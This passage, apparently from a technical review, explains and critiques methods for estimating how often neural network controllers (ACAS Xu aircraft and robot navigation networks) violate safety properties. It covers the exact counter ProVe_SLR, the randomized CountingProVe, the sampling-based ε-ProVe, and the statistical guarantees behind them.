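The need for tighter bounds is probably greater than the paper's estimate implies. For five inputs with 12 splits on each, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli count 5 × 2^12 boxes at 5 seconds apiece, or about 28 hours. But they add the box counts for the five inputs when they should multiply them, which gives 2^60 boxes if none settles early. Exact counting is feasible only because most boxes settle after far fewer splits.

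ProVe_SLR finished on all seven networks, while a counter with plain intervals and no parallel computing reached the 24-hour limit on every one. For φ2 on ACAS Xu, ProVe_SLR found unsafe fractions of 1.43% for network 4_3, 0.15% for 4_9 and 2.2% for 5_8, in an average of 8 hours and 34 minutes. The reported time saving of 64.3% compares this average with the 24-hour limit, so the true saving is at least that large. The experiment changes both the bounds and the hardware, so it doesn't separate their effects.

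The network with the smallest unsafe fraction, 4_9, took the longest, at 12 hours 21 minutes. The navigation networks took less time even though they have more inputs. They took between 3 hours 12 minutes and 4 hours 20 minutes with nine inputs, and 5 hours 41 minutes with 13. Their smaller size helps, and the shape of the region probably does too. In the property shown for the nine-input networks, seven inputs vary by only 0.03 to 0.05, so there is little to split along those dimensions.

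For 4_9, a million random samples had already given the same figure, 0.15%. The exact count adds certainty, which Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli argue matters when failures are rare. On a network with three inputs, a million samples found no violation, whereas ProVe_SLR found an unsafe fraction of 0.00012%. This example is weaker than it looks, because at that fraction a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average and none in 30% of runs. The 3/n rule would also have given a correct upper limit of 0.0003%.

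Exact counters are also useful for checking other methods on small boxes. Marzari and colleagues used ProVe to check the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe returned for one network, because exact counting over the full region would have been too slow.

### CountingProVe: one random path through the tree

CountingProVe avoids most of the tree. Marzari and colleagues adapted the idea from a 2007 method by Gomes and colleagues for counting the solutions of logical formulas. If every cut divided the violations equally between the two halves, a single box at depth s would contain a share 2^(−s) of all violations. One could count that box exactly and multiply by 2^s. Real violations are not spread so evenly, so the algorithm chooses its cuts to balance them. One run goes as follows:

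1. Try to count the current box exactly, and give up after a fraction of a second.
2. If the count didn't finish, draw random points in the box until m of them are violations. If there are too few, use whatever turned up.
3. Take the next input dimension in turn and find the median of the violations along it.
4. Cut the box at the median.
5. Toss a fair coin, keep one side and discard the other.
6. Return to step 1. When the exact count succeeds after s cuts, compute the estimate

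p̂ = 2^(s−β) × r × α_1 × α_2 × … × α_s.

Here r is the unsafe fraction of the last box, and α_i is the share of the box's volume kept after cut i. The product of the α's is the last box's share of the original region, so r times this product is the volume of violations in the last box divided by the volume of the original region. β is a small safety margin that lowers the estimate. The algorithm does t runs and returns the smallest estimate as a lower bound on the unsafe fraction.

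In practice, Marzari and colleagues skip the early attempts at an exact count because they would time out. They first make a fixed number of cuts, 17 for the ablations on Model_2_56 and 45 for the ACAS Xu networks.

### Why the lower bound is valid wherever the cuts fall

Let p be the true unsafe fraction, and take any one violating input. Each coin toss keeps the side that contains it with probability ½, wherever the cut is. After s cuts it is still in the last box with probability 2^(−s). The expected volume of violations in the last box is therefore 2^(−s) times the total volume of violations. The factor 2^s in the estimate cancels this, which leaves

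E[p̂] = 2^(−β) p.

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be much larger than its mean: it reaches a value a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Setting a = p gives

Pr(p̂ ≥ p) ≤ 2^(−β) p / p = 2^(−β).

The smallest of t independent estimates is too high only if all t are too high, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). The algorithm needs a positive margin β because with β = 0 this bound would be 1 and therefore useless.

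Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, so βt = 7. The lower bound therefore holds with confidence at least 1 − 2^(−7), or about 99.2%.

For an upper bound, they run the algorithm again with safe and unsafe swapped. This gives a lower bound on the safe rate, and one minus that is an upper bound on the unsafe fraction, also with 99.2% confidence. They then state that the interval between the two bounds holds with the same confidence, and Marzari repeats this in the thesis. That claim is slightly too strong, because the probability that at least one bound fails may be as high as 2 × 0.78%, so the proof supports only about 98.4% confidence for the interval. Using 383 runs per side instead of 350 raises this to 99%.

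The proof does not depend on cutting at the median, so a bad cut makes the bound looser but still correct. In the running example, the median of the violations along x1 is at (1 − √0.5)/2, or about 0.146, which divides the unsafe triangle into two parts of area 0.0625 each.

| Cut of x1 | Side kept | Share of volume kept | Unsafe fraction of that side | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.146 | left | 0.146 | 42.7% | 0.125 × 2^(−β) |
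| 0.146 | right | 0.854 | 7.3% | 0.125 × 2^(−β) |
| 0.5 | left | 0.5 | 25% | 0.25 × 2^(−β) |
| 0.5 | right | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |

With the median cut and β = 0.02, both sides give 12.3%, just below the true 12.5%. With the cut at 0.5, a run gives either about twice the true value or zero. Over 350 runs, the minimum is almost certain to be zero, which is a correct but uninformative lower bound.

Halving and median cuts therefore suit different purposes. The cut at 0.5 works well for the exact method because it settles half of the square at once, whereas the median cut settles none of it. If the coin picks the right-hand side, 85% of the square remains, so the box may still be too large to count quickly. Marzari and colleagues prove that CountingProVe runs in polynomial time by assuming that each cut shrinks the problem by at least a fixed fraction, which median cuts don't guarantee.

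The choice of dimension matters less here than in the exact method. An exact median along any dimension divides the violations equally, so splitting along each dimension in turn does not harm the estimate. The choice still affects the shape of the last box, and therefore how long the final count takes.

### What sets the width of the interval

If every cut were perfectly balanced, every run would return 2^(−β)p for the unsafe fraction and 2^(−β)(1 − p) for the safe rate. The interval would run from 2^(−β)p to 1 − 2^(−β)(1 − p), so its width would be 1 − 2^(−β) whatever the value of p. This floor explains most of the results that Marzari and colleagues report for different values of β on Model_2_56, where the true unsafe fraction is 55.22%:

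| β | t | Interval with perfect cuts | Reported interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.5% to 55.8% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.5% to 58.2% | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.5% to 84.2% | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 s |

With β = 1.5, the algorithm multiplies each estimate by 2^(−1.5), or about 0.35. The lower bound is then about a third of the true rate, and the estimated safe rate shrinks by the same factor, so the interval covers most of the range from 0 to 100%. The cuts in that run were nearly perfect, so the interval's width comes almost entirely from β.

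A smaller β needs more runs for the same confidence, because βt has to stay near 7. Lowering the confidence saves time without changing the interval's width much. With β = 0.02, 137 runs take 14 minutes and give an interval 3.48 points wide at 85% confidence, compared with 34 minutes and 3.37 points at 99%.

The rest of the width comes from errors in the medians. Suppose each cut puts 51% of the violations on one side and 49% on the other. Landing on the smaller side lowers the estimate by 2%, and landing on the larger side raises it by as much. The algorithm takes the minimum over all runs, so these errors don't cancel as they would tend to in an average. Among 350 runs of 17 cuts each, one will probably land on the smaller side at least 14 times, which makes its estimate about 20% too low. Adding runs increases the confidence but also makes such a low estimate more likely.

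More samples give better medians. With β = 0.02, t = 350 and 17 cuts, the results for Model_2_56 were:

| Samples for the median (m) | Interval | Width in points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 52.59% to 66.36% | 13.8 | 13 min |
| 1 million | 51.45% to 57.2% | 5.74 | 24 min |
| 1.5 million | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.37 | 34 min |
| 3 million | 53.41% to 56.63% | 3.21 | 40 min |
| 5 million | 54.17% to 56.42% | 2.24 | 60 min |

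The width falls towards the floor of 1.38 points. As the theory predicts, all five intervals contain the true value, even where the medians are poor.

The choice of verifier affects only the running time. With the same random seed, three exact counters produced the same interval for Model_5_95, 92.42% to 96.22%, in 150 to 185 minutes. One of them, BaB, had failed to count that network's full region in 24 hours, but it could handle the last box because 79 cuts had made it small.

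Rounding matters more. On φ2, the intervals were about 65 points wide with inputs rounded to one decimal digit, 2.83 points with three digits, and 2.2 points with five, while the time rose from 242 to 315 minutes.

### Results on aircraft and robot networks

Marzari and colleagues ran CountingProVe on 34 ACAS Xu networks with φ2. The intervals had an average width of 2.83 points and took an average of 242 minutes. The ProVe_SLR paper makes it possible to compare the lower bounds with exact values, and it also tests CountingProVe_SLR, which uses the faster counter for the last box and so needs fewer cuts:

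| Network | Exact fraction | CountingProVe lower bound | CountingProVe_SLR lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4_3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 1.32% (2 h 4 min) | 1.28% (45 min) |
| ACAS Xu 4_9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.093% (2 h 23 min) | 0.10% (59 min) |
| ACAS Xu 5_8 | 2.2% (4 h 35 min) | 1.96% (2 h 10 min) | 1.76% (51 min) |
| Model_9_1 | 27.98% (3 h 46 min) | 26.47% (2 h 17 min) | 25.98% (42 min) |
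| Model_9_2 | 20.88% (4 h 20 min) | 19.73% (2 h 31 min) | 19.95% (48 min) |
| Model_9_3 | 25.62% (3 h 12 min) | 24.64% (2 h 2 min) | 24.26% (47 min) |
| Model_13_64 | 22.13% (5 h 41 min) | 20.99% (3 h 21 min) | 21.24% (1 h 30 min) |

No lower bound exceeds the exact value. The bounds are about 93% to 96% of the exact value on the navigation networks, but only about 62% to 67% on 4_9, where violations are rare and the medians are computed from fewer points.

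The upper bounds are much less useful for small fractions, because the floor of 1.38 points applies there too. Network 4_9 has an unsafe fraction of 0.15%, and its interval runs from 0.10% to 2.61%. The interval for 5_7, whose fraction is nearly twenty times as large, runs from 1.75% to 5.15%. The intervals overlap, so they don't show which network is safer. For φ3, which holds on the ACAS Xu networks, the five published upper bounds lie between 2.26% and 2.88%, which is correct but far from a proof of safety. Network 3_3, one of the 34, has an interval from 0% to 2.54% even though it has no violations.

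Plain sampling gives a similar kind of guarantee with far less computation. For network 2_1, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to produce an interval from 0.45% to 5.01%. The 0.6-second sampling run on the same network gave an interval about 0.03 percentage points wide, at 95% confidence. On Model_2_56, the largest setting in the ablation uses five million samples to compute a median. A Hoeffding interval from that many samples would be 0.15 points wide at 99% confidence, while the interval CountingProVe produced in an hour was 2.24 points wide.

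CountingProVe is therefore hard to recommend to a developer who only wants the unsafe fraction. It would be most useful when failures are extremely rare, because with balanced cuts the lower bound is a fixed percentage of p, however small p is. Uniform sampling would then find too few violations to balance the cuts, but the proof holds wherever the points come from. A search designed to find violations could supply the points instead, though Marzari and colleagues did not test this.

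CountingProVe also keeps only one box in each run, so it doesn't produce the map of unsafe regions needed for a shield. The exact method produces that map but takes many hours per network. ε-ProVe produces one faster by replacing the verifier with random samples in each box.

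## How ε-ProVe sorts the input space by sampling

ε-ProVe builds the same kind of tree as the exact method, but it judges each box from a few thousand random points instead of a proof. Marzari and colleagues designed it to list the safe regions of a property, and it can list the unsafe ones in the same way. It starts with the whole input region as the only unresolved box and repeats five steps:

1. Take an unresolved box.
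2. Draw n inputs uniformly at random from the box and compute g for each.
3. Find the smallest and the largest of the n values.
4. If the smallest is at least zero, label the box safe. If the largest is negative, label it unsafe.
5. Otherwise, choose an input dimension and a value, cut the box in two there, and add both parts to the unresolved boxes.

The loop stops when no unresolved boxes remain or when all of them have reached the precision limit. The published pseudocode joins these two conditions with the wrong logical operator and would run forever on a slanted border, so an implementer should follow the text. In their main experiments, Marzari and colleagues used n = 3,500 samples per box and a limit of s = 18 splits, which gave the best trade-off between speed and accuracy in early tests. The limit must apply to the successive splits leading to each box, because 18 splits in total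 would produce only 19 boxes, and the published runs return up to 2,875 safe ones. A full tree of that depth has 524,287 boxes, so a run evaluates the network at most about 1.8 billion times.

In the running example, suppose ε-ProVe halves x1 and x2 in turn. The square contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so ε-ProVe first cuts it at x1 = 0.5. Every sample in the right half is safe, so ε-ProVe labels that half safe. The left half is still mixed, so ε-ProVe cuts it at x2 = 0.5 and labels the upper part safe. After four levels of cuts, 13/16 of the square is labelled safe, 1/16 is labelled unsafe and 2/16 is unresolved, as on the 4 × 4 grid. By the 18th level, ε-ProVe has examined 1,535 boxes with 5.4 million samples, and it returns 257 safe boxes and 255 unsafe boxes. These labels are almost certain to be right, because the smaller class takes up at least an eighth of the volume of every mixed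 box.

### An output range that is too narrow

A sound verifier computes an output range at least as wide as the true one. The sampled range is never wider than the true range, because each sampled value is an actual output of the network, and it is normally narrower. On the whole unit square, the true output runs from −0.5 to 1.5, and 3,500 samples typically give about −0.48 to 1.48.

ε-ProVe's sampled range always resolves a wholly safe box at the first attempt, whereas a range that is too wide can leave it unresolved. For the network whose output is always 0.3, interval arithmetic needed four boxes, but ε-ProVe would need only one because a single sample gives exactly 0.3. However, ε-ProVe can label a mixed box safe if no sample lands in the unsafe part, while a range that is too wide can't cause a mixed box to be mislabelled.

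Sampling takes little compute because it only requires running the network, and the n runs in a box can go through in one batch. It doesn't need to approximate ReLUs with straight lines, and extra layers don't make the range looser, as they often do with interval arithmetic.

The label depends only on the signs of the two extreme values. *ProbVerNet*, the public code for ε-ProVe and several related tools, illustrates this with a two-output network. The property requires the first output to be at least as large as the second, and the code replaces the two outputs with 1 if the property holds and −1 if it doesn't. The sampled range then records only whether the samples were all safe, all unsafe or mixed.

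With many inputs, the sampled range can be much too narrow and still barely affect the volume estimate. If the running example had 22 inputs, with y = x1 + x2 + … + x22 − 0.5, the true range would be −0.5 to 21.5. But 3,500 samples would typically span only about 6 to 15, so ε-ProVe would label the whole region safe at the first attempt. That label would be wrong because the corner near the origin is unsafe, but the corner takes up only about 2 × 10^−28 of the volume. The amount of unsafe volume that ε-ProVe can miss this way depends on n, and a theorem on sample sizes gives a limit.

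### What to do with the leftover boxes

Let S, U and L be the shares of the region that ε-ProVe labels safe, labels unsafe and leaves unresolved, so that S + U + L = 1. If the labels are right, the unsafe fraction lies between U and U + L. ε-ProVe reports S as the safe rate, which treats every unresolved input as unsafe. The reported safe rate is therefore too low by the safe part of L. In the running example, 0.098% of the square is unresolved after 18 splits and half of that is safe, so ε-ProVe reports 87.45% instead of 87.5%.

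Marzari and colleagues report only S. Dropping the leftover makes sense for someone who needs a list of safe boxes, but less sense for someone who needs the unsafe fraction. ε-ProVe has already drawn 3,500 samples in each leftover box, and putting them into the stratified formula would give an estimate of the unsafe fraction without further sampling. In the running example, this estimate would be very close to 12.5%.

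### How fast the leftover shrinks

As with the exact method, k halvings of each side in the running example leave 2^(k−1) boxes along the diagonal. Each has area 2^(−2k), which makes the unresolved area

2^(k−1) × 2^(−2k) = 2^(−k−1),

so each further halving of both sides halves the leftover.

With d inputs, roughly c × 2^(k(d−1)) boxes stay unresolved, where c depends on how large the border is and how it tilts. Each has volume 2^(−kd), so the leftover is about c × 2^(−k). If s successive splits are spread evenly over the inputs, then k = s/d, which gives

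L ≈ c × 2^(−s/d).

In the running example c is ½. With c = 1, the formula gives:

| Inputs | Halvings of each input at s = 18 | Leftover at s = 18 | Splits needed for a leftover of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.2% | 18 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 8.2% | 45 |
| 22 | 0.8 | 57% | 198 |

Eighteen splits can cut each of two inputs nine times, but they can't cut each of 22 inputs once. With d inputs, halving the unresolved volume takes d more splits and multiplies the number of unresolved boxes by 2^(d−1). This factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and about two million for 22.

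Marzari and colleagues say they expect sides between 2^(1/s) and 2^(d/s) with s = 18. Both values exceed 1, but a box inside a region of side 1 can't have sides longer than 1. They presumably mean 2^(−s), if every cut falls on the same input, and 2^(−s/d), if the cuts are spread evenly across the inputs.

### Published results

The table shows eight of the 42 tests that Marzari and colleagues ran. The reference safe rate comes from an exact count for the two-input models and from a million random samples for the others. The relative gap is how far the reported safe rate falls below the reference, as a percentage of the reference.

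| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe rate from ε-ProVe | Reference safe rate | Relative gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.74% | 0.4 s |
| Model_2_56 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 1.75% | 0.3 s |
| Model_2_68 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% | 2.07% | 0.3 s |
| ACAS Xu 2_1, φ2 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 1.81% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 4_9, φ2 | 5 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.85% | 0.23% | 4.3 s |
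| ACAS Xu 5_8, φ2 | 5 | 2,357 | 95.15% | 97.74% | 2.65% | 27.5 s |
| MN_1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 4.24% | 60.6 s |
| MN_3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 5.33% | 75.5 s |

The exact counts for the two-input models took more than three hours each. ε-ProVe came within a percentage point of them in less than half a second and also returned a list of boxes. No ε-ProVe test took longer than 76 seconds.

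The mean relative gap is 1.27% over all 42 tests, and 1.44% without the five tests on networks that have no violations. In those five, ε-ProVe labeled the whole region safe after one round of 3,500 samples, and the gap is zero. One round is weak evidence that the whole region is safe, because if 0.02% of it were unsafe, all 3,500 samples would miss the unsafe part about half the time.

When most of the region is safe, measuring the gap against the safe rate makes it look small. For network 2_1, the reported safe rate implies that up to 2.53% of the region is unsafe, more than three times the true figure of about 0.75%. Comparing networks by their reported safe rates can therefore rank them in the wrong order. Network 2_8 has a reported safe rate of 97.52%, slightly better than 97.47% for 2_1, but random sampling puts its unsafe fraction at 1.94%, more than twice that of 2_1. A developer choosing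 between the two should use the 0.6-second sampling run.

Boetius and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on the ACAS Xu networks themselves for *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). The results for three of them can be compared with the exact counts from ProVe_SLR:

| Network | Exact unsafe fraction | Upper bound, original run | Upper bound, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
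| ACAS Xu 4_3 | 1.43% | 2.62% (18.9 s) | 3.61% (65 s) |
| ACAS Xu 4_9 | 0.15% | 0.38% (4.3 s) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| ACAS Xu 5_8 | 2.20% | 4.85% (27.5 s) | 4.52% (57 s) |

All six bounds are correct and between 1.8 and 4.9 times the exact value. Each run examines thousands of boxes, so random sampling alone can't explain such large differences between the runs. A different splitting rule or precision limit is a more likely cause, and different hardware probably accounts for some of the extra time.

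### Why the 22-input networks do better than the formula

For MN_3, the formula gives a leftover of 57%, but the reported safe rate is only 3 percentage points too low, so the true leftover is around 6% if about half of it is safe. For the two-input models, the formula underestimates the leftover. Their safe rates are 0.6 to 0.8 points too low, more than ten times the shortfall in the running example.

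The two-input result is easier to explain. A trained network's border can be long and bent, which makes c larger. The published results also use a splitting rule that cuts where the samples separate best, not at the midpoint, so some boxes that reach the 18th split may still be fairly large.

For the navigation networks, sampling may resolve boxes that the formula counts as unresolved, because the formula counts every box that the border touches. If the border crosses only a corner of a box, the unsafe part can be so small that 3,500 samples miss it, as in the 22-input version of the running example. A sound verifier would have to keep cutting such a box.

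This can't be the main reason, though. Suppose the output depended equally on all 22 inputs and the border ran through the middle of the region, making about half of it unsafe. After ε-ProVe had halved the ranges of 18 inputs once each, the sum of the inputs would still vary so much inside a typical box that 3,500 samples would almost always include both safe and unsafe points. A rough calculation with the normal distribution gives a leftover of more than 99%, so ε-ProVe would return almost nothing.

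The border in MN_3 must therefore depend mainly on a few of the inputs. If only m inputs matter and all the cuts fall on those, the leftover is about 2^(−s/m), so a leftover of 6% corresponds to m of four or five. This is plausible for a robot with an obstacle in front of it, because the property restricts some of the sensor readings to narrow ranges, and the network's output changes little along those inputs. The splitting rule also helps, because it chooses the dimension from the samples and so rarely cuts along an input that makes no difference. A rule that took the 22 inputs in turn would make most of its 18 cuts along inputs that don't matter.

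So the number of inputs is a poor guide to how well ε-ProVe will do on a particular network. The number of inputs that affect the border within the property's region is a better guide, but a developer seldom knows it beforehand. If the leftover barely shrinks when s goes up by a few splits, that suggests many inputs affect the border.

The 22-input networks still take the most time. ε-ProVe took nearly three times as long on MN_3 as on network 2_1, although MN_3 runs faster and ε-ProVe returned about a third as many safe boxes for it. On MN_3, ε-ProVe probably examined many more boxes that stayed mixed until the limit.

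### Newer tests

In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) tested ε-ProVe on four control tasks. They used it to find the region where the network picks a particular action. They set a target for coverage, the share of that region inside the returned boxes, and estimated coverage with 10,000 random samples. The error is the share of the boxes' volume outside the region.

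| Task | Target coverage | Coverage reached | Boxes | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 90% | 90.48% | 122 | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 75% | 76.47% | 72 | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Lunarlander (landing a spacecraft) | 75% | 76.51% | 440 | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin (joining another aircraft in formation) | 90% | 85.02% | 4,929 | 0.3% | 260 s |

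The error stayed within the 0.5% that Marzari and colleagues had allowed, although it reached that limit on Lunarlander. On Dubinsrejoin, ε-ProVe had memory problems before it reached the target. The property there has more parts than the others. The network has two groups of four scores, and the first score in each group must be the highest, so six comparisons between scores bound the region.

The method can need a lot of memory, because each extra level of cuts can multiply the number of boxes along the border. Almost five thousand boxes are also hard for a person to interpret. Marzari and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to using a single tree, where a cut that helps in one part of a box also divides everything else in the box along the same line, even a large region that could have stayed whole.

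### Using the boxes to correct a robot

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, used the boxes to build a safety layer for two robots, a Turtlebot3 that drives indoors and a boat that monitors water quality. A network trained by reinforcement learning steers each robot. Its inputs are 15 range readings, the robot's position and orientation, and the distance and direction of the target, and it outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The safety layer works as follows:

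1. During training, record the inputs at which the network takes an action that leads to a collision.
2. After training, define by hand a small region around each of these inputs, together with a property that rules out the bad action.
3. Use ε-ProVe to list the unsafe boxes in each region.
4. Remove those boxes from the regions and call the remainder the safe set.
5. While the robot is moving, correct any action that would take it out of the safe set.

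The regions describe what the robot senses, not where it is on a map, so a new environment doesn't require repeating steps 1 to 4.

Step 5 relies on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The robot must always satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge, α(h) is close to zero, so h may hardly fall at all, and the robot can't cross. At each step, an optimizer finds the smallest change to the two speeds that satisfies the inequality. If the network's own choice already satisfies it, the change is zero.

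With the layer in place, the networks had no collisions over 100 test runs in simulation and reached their targets more often. The layer also freed robots that had stopped moving, a common fault in networks trained with strict collision penalties. On a real Turtlebot3, the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100% and the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero.

The real-world figures are averages over ten runs with the three best trained networks. Ten runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 26%. If each network had ten runs, making thirty in total, the limit is about 10%.

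It is also unclear how much the boxes contributed. Marzari and colleagues define the barrier as

h(x) = (distance to the nearest detected obstacle)² − d_safe²,

where d_safe is the larger of a fixed threshold and the squared distance from the robot to the center of an unsafe area. The boxes affect the barrier only through these centers, so their sizes and shapes play no part. As printed, the formula also makes the required distance grow as the robot moves away from an unsafe area, which is probably a mistake. A barrier with the fixed threshold alone would already keep the robot away from detected obstacles, and the experiments don't include one for comparison.

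The leftover boxes cause a further problem in step 4. Marzari and colleagues call their use of ε-ProVe conservative because, they argue, mistaking a safe area for an unsafe one is acceptable and the reverse is not. Dropping the leftover boxes is conservative when the output is a list of safe boxes, but here the output is a list of unsafe boxes to remove, so whatever ε-ProVe leaves unresolved stays in the safe set. On the 8 × 8 grid of the running example, removing the six unsafe boxes would leave a quarter of the unsafe triangle in the "safe" set. Removing the unresolved boxes too would fix this, but it would also remove some safe volume.

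## What ε-ProVe guarantees

Theorem 4 of the ε-ProVe paper limits the errors that come from judging boxes by their samples. It gives two guarantees, both with a chosen confidence 1 − δ:

- Purity: in every box that ε-ProVe labels safe, at least a share R of the volume is truly safe.
- Coverage: the safe boxes contain at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the true safe volume. Here d is the number of inputs, and k measures how large the pieces of the safe region are compared with the smallest box.

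Marzari and colleagues chose R = 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9% for their experiments. The purity part of the guarantee holds up well, with some corrections, but the coverage part doesn't apply to the published runs.

### Purity of a single box

The reasoning is the same as for a uniform sample with no failures, but applied to one box. If more than a share 1 − R of the box is unsafe, n independent points all land in the safe part with probability below R^n. This is the chance that ε-ProVe wrongly labels the box safe. Setting R^n equal to δ gives the required number of samples:

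n = ln δ / ln R.

For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379.

In 1942, the statistician Samuel Wilks published a more general result about what he called tolerance limits. If we draw n random values of some quantity, then with probability 1 − R^n, at least a share R of all further values will be no lower than the smallest one drawn. The reason is that some cutoff separates the lowest 1 − R of the distribution from the rest. The smallest draw lies above this cutoff only if all n draws miss the lowest part, which happens with probability R^n. ε-ProVe uses the case in which the smallest sampled value of g is at least zero. The result requires no knowledge of how the outputs are distributed, so it applies to any network.

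Nuclear engineers use the same formula when each run of a reactor simulation takes a lot of computation. Porter (2019), in *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, says the formula is popular because it is simple and fits existing regulation. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, lists 59 runs for R = 95% at 95% confidence and 459 runs for R = 99% at 99% confidence.

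Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, show how people can misread such a result. They built an artificial device with 2,500 states, of which 25 (1%) were risky. In 55 of 100 random samples of 59 states, none was risky. This is consistent with the formula, because a guarantee that at least 95% of the states are safe allows 1% to be risky. They also note that the same 59 runs support a claim of 98% at only 70% confidence, so neither percentage means much without the other.

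### Many boxes at once

A run returns hundreds or thousands of boxes, and the purity guarantee should hold for all of them together. ε-ProVe draws fresh samples in each box, so Marzari and colleagues multiply the probabilities. All m boxes are pure enough with probability at least (1 − R^n)^m, and requiring this to be at least 1 − δ gives

n ≥ ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln R.

For 10,000 boxes, the paper gives n = 3,250, rounded up to 3,500 for the experiments, although the formula gives 3,216. The other entries in the table below follow from the formula.

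| Purity R | 1 box, 95% confidence | 1 box, 99.9% confidence | 10,000 boxes, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 135 | 315 |
| 99% | 299 | 688 | 1,604 |
| 99.5% | 598 | 1,379 | 3,216 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 16,110 |

The number of samples needed per box grows with the logarithm of the number of boxes, so going from one box to 10,000 multiplies it by only 2.3. But cutting the permitted unsafe share from 0.5% to 0.1% takes five times as many samples.

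ε-ProVe is also stricter than its own guarantee. One unsafe sample among 3,500 makes it split a box, although a box with R = 99.5% could produce 17 or so. Hallee describes higher-order versions of the formula, which discard the most extreme results in exchange for a larger sample. Applied to ε-ProVe, about 3,800 samples per box would allow one failure at the same purity and confidence for 10,000 boxes. This might save some splits near the border, but Marzari and colleagues did not try it.

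### Which boxes to count

The theorem only requires m to be at least the number of safe boxes returned or the number of unsafe ones, whichever is greater. This is too low, because ε-ProVe also tests every box it later splits, and each of those tests is another chance to make a mistake.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that ε-ProVe tests 1,000 boxes, each slightly more than 0.5% unsafe, with 1,379 samples per box, the correct number for m = 1. Each box has about a 0.1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If exactly one passes, ε-ProVe returns one box, as assumed, but wrongly labels it safe.

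The remedy is to count every box tested in m. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) applies this rule to an adaptive search with simulated bounds, where the permitted error probability must cover every bound the search uses. Marzari and colleagues do the same in their later work on random trees, where they set n using the largest possible number of candidate boxes, including those they reject.

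The correction is small. With 3,500 samples, a box that is 0.5% unsafe passes with probability 0.995^3500, or about 1 in 42 million. Even if a run tests all 524,287 boxes of a full tree with 18 levels of splits, the chance of any such mistake is at most 1.26%, so the confidence is at least 98.7% instead of 99.9%. Raising n from 3,500 to 4,006 would restore 99.9%.

Actual runs test far fewer boxes than that. Judging by the speed of plain sampling on ACAS Xu network 2_1, the ε-ProVe run on that network could have tested at most about 13,000 boxes. A sample size of 3,500 is enough for 41,600 boxes. An implementer who wants a strict guarantee could stop the run at 41,600 tests and leave the remaining boxes unresolved.

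The purity guarantee holds no matter how ε-ProVe chooses its cuts, because it draws new samples after each cut. A poor choice of dimension or cutting point leads to more tests but hardly affects the number of samples needed per test.

### From pure boxes to a safe rate

Marzari and colleagues describe the total volume S of the safe boxes as a lower estimate of the safe rate. The theorem doesn't quite support this, because up to 0.5% of each safe box may be unsafe. The guaranteed lower bound is

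safe rate ≥ R × S.

In the 22-input version of the running example, ε-ProVe would report a safe rate of 100%, slightly above the true value, which shows why the factor R is necessary. The theorem in the random-tree paper by Marzari and colleagues does include this factor.

For network 2_1, the correction lowers the guaranteed safe rate from 97.47% to 96.98%, so the upper bound on the unsafe fraction rises from 2.53% to 3.02%. The correction matters more when failures are rare. For network 4_9, the upper bound rises from 0.38% to 0.88%, and for network 3_3, which has no violations, it rises from zero to 0.5%. With R = 99.5%, no ε-ProVe run can guarantee an unsafe fraction below 0.5%, but a developer may well care about much rarer failures.

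The correction assumes that every safe box contains the largest unsafe fraction the theorem permits, which is very unlikely. A check with an exact counter shows that the actual error is usually much smaller.

### Checking 252 boxes exactly

Marzari and colleagues ran the exact counter ProVe on each of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe returned as safe for Model_2_68. It found no violations in 250 of them and unsafe shares of 0.031% and 0.0488% in the other two.

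The paper notes that both figures fall below a limit of 0.05%. But 1 − R is 0.5%, ten times higher, so the paper probably misplaced a decimal point. Both boxes are well below the correct limit. They also fell below 0.05% partly by luck, since a box with an unsafe share of 0.0488% passes 3,500 samples about 18% of the time, and one slightly above 0.05% would pass almost as often. Guaranteeing 0.05% for 10,000 boxes would take about 32,000 samples per box.

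Both boxes are tiny, and their unsafe parts add up to a mislabelled area of about five billionths of the unit square. The correction by R lowers this network's guaranteed safe rate from 31.07% to 30.91%, although the exact check shows that essentially all of the 31.07% is safe.

This is good evidence for one two-input network, but a single run can't test a confidence of 99.9%, and networks with more inputs may behave differently. The 0.5% error that Marzari and colleagues later measured on Lunarlander is odd, because for the average over all boxes to reach 0.5%, at least one box must be at least 0.5% impure, and this should almost never happen with 3,500 samples per box. The run may have used fewer samples, or the measurement may have been noisy.

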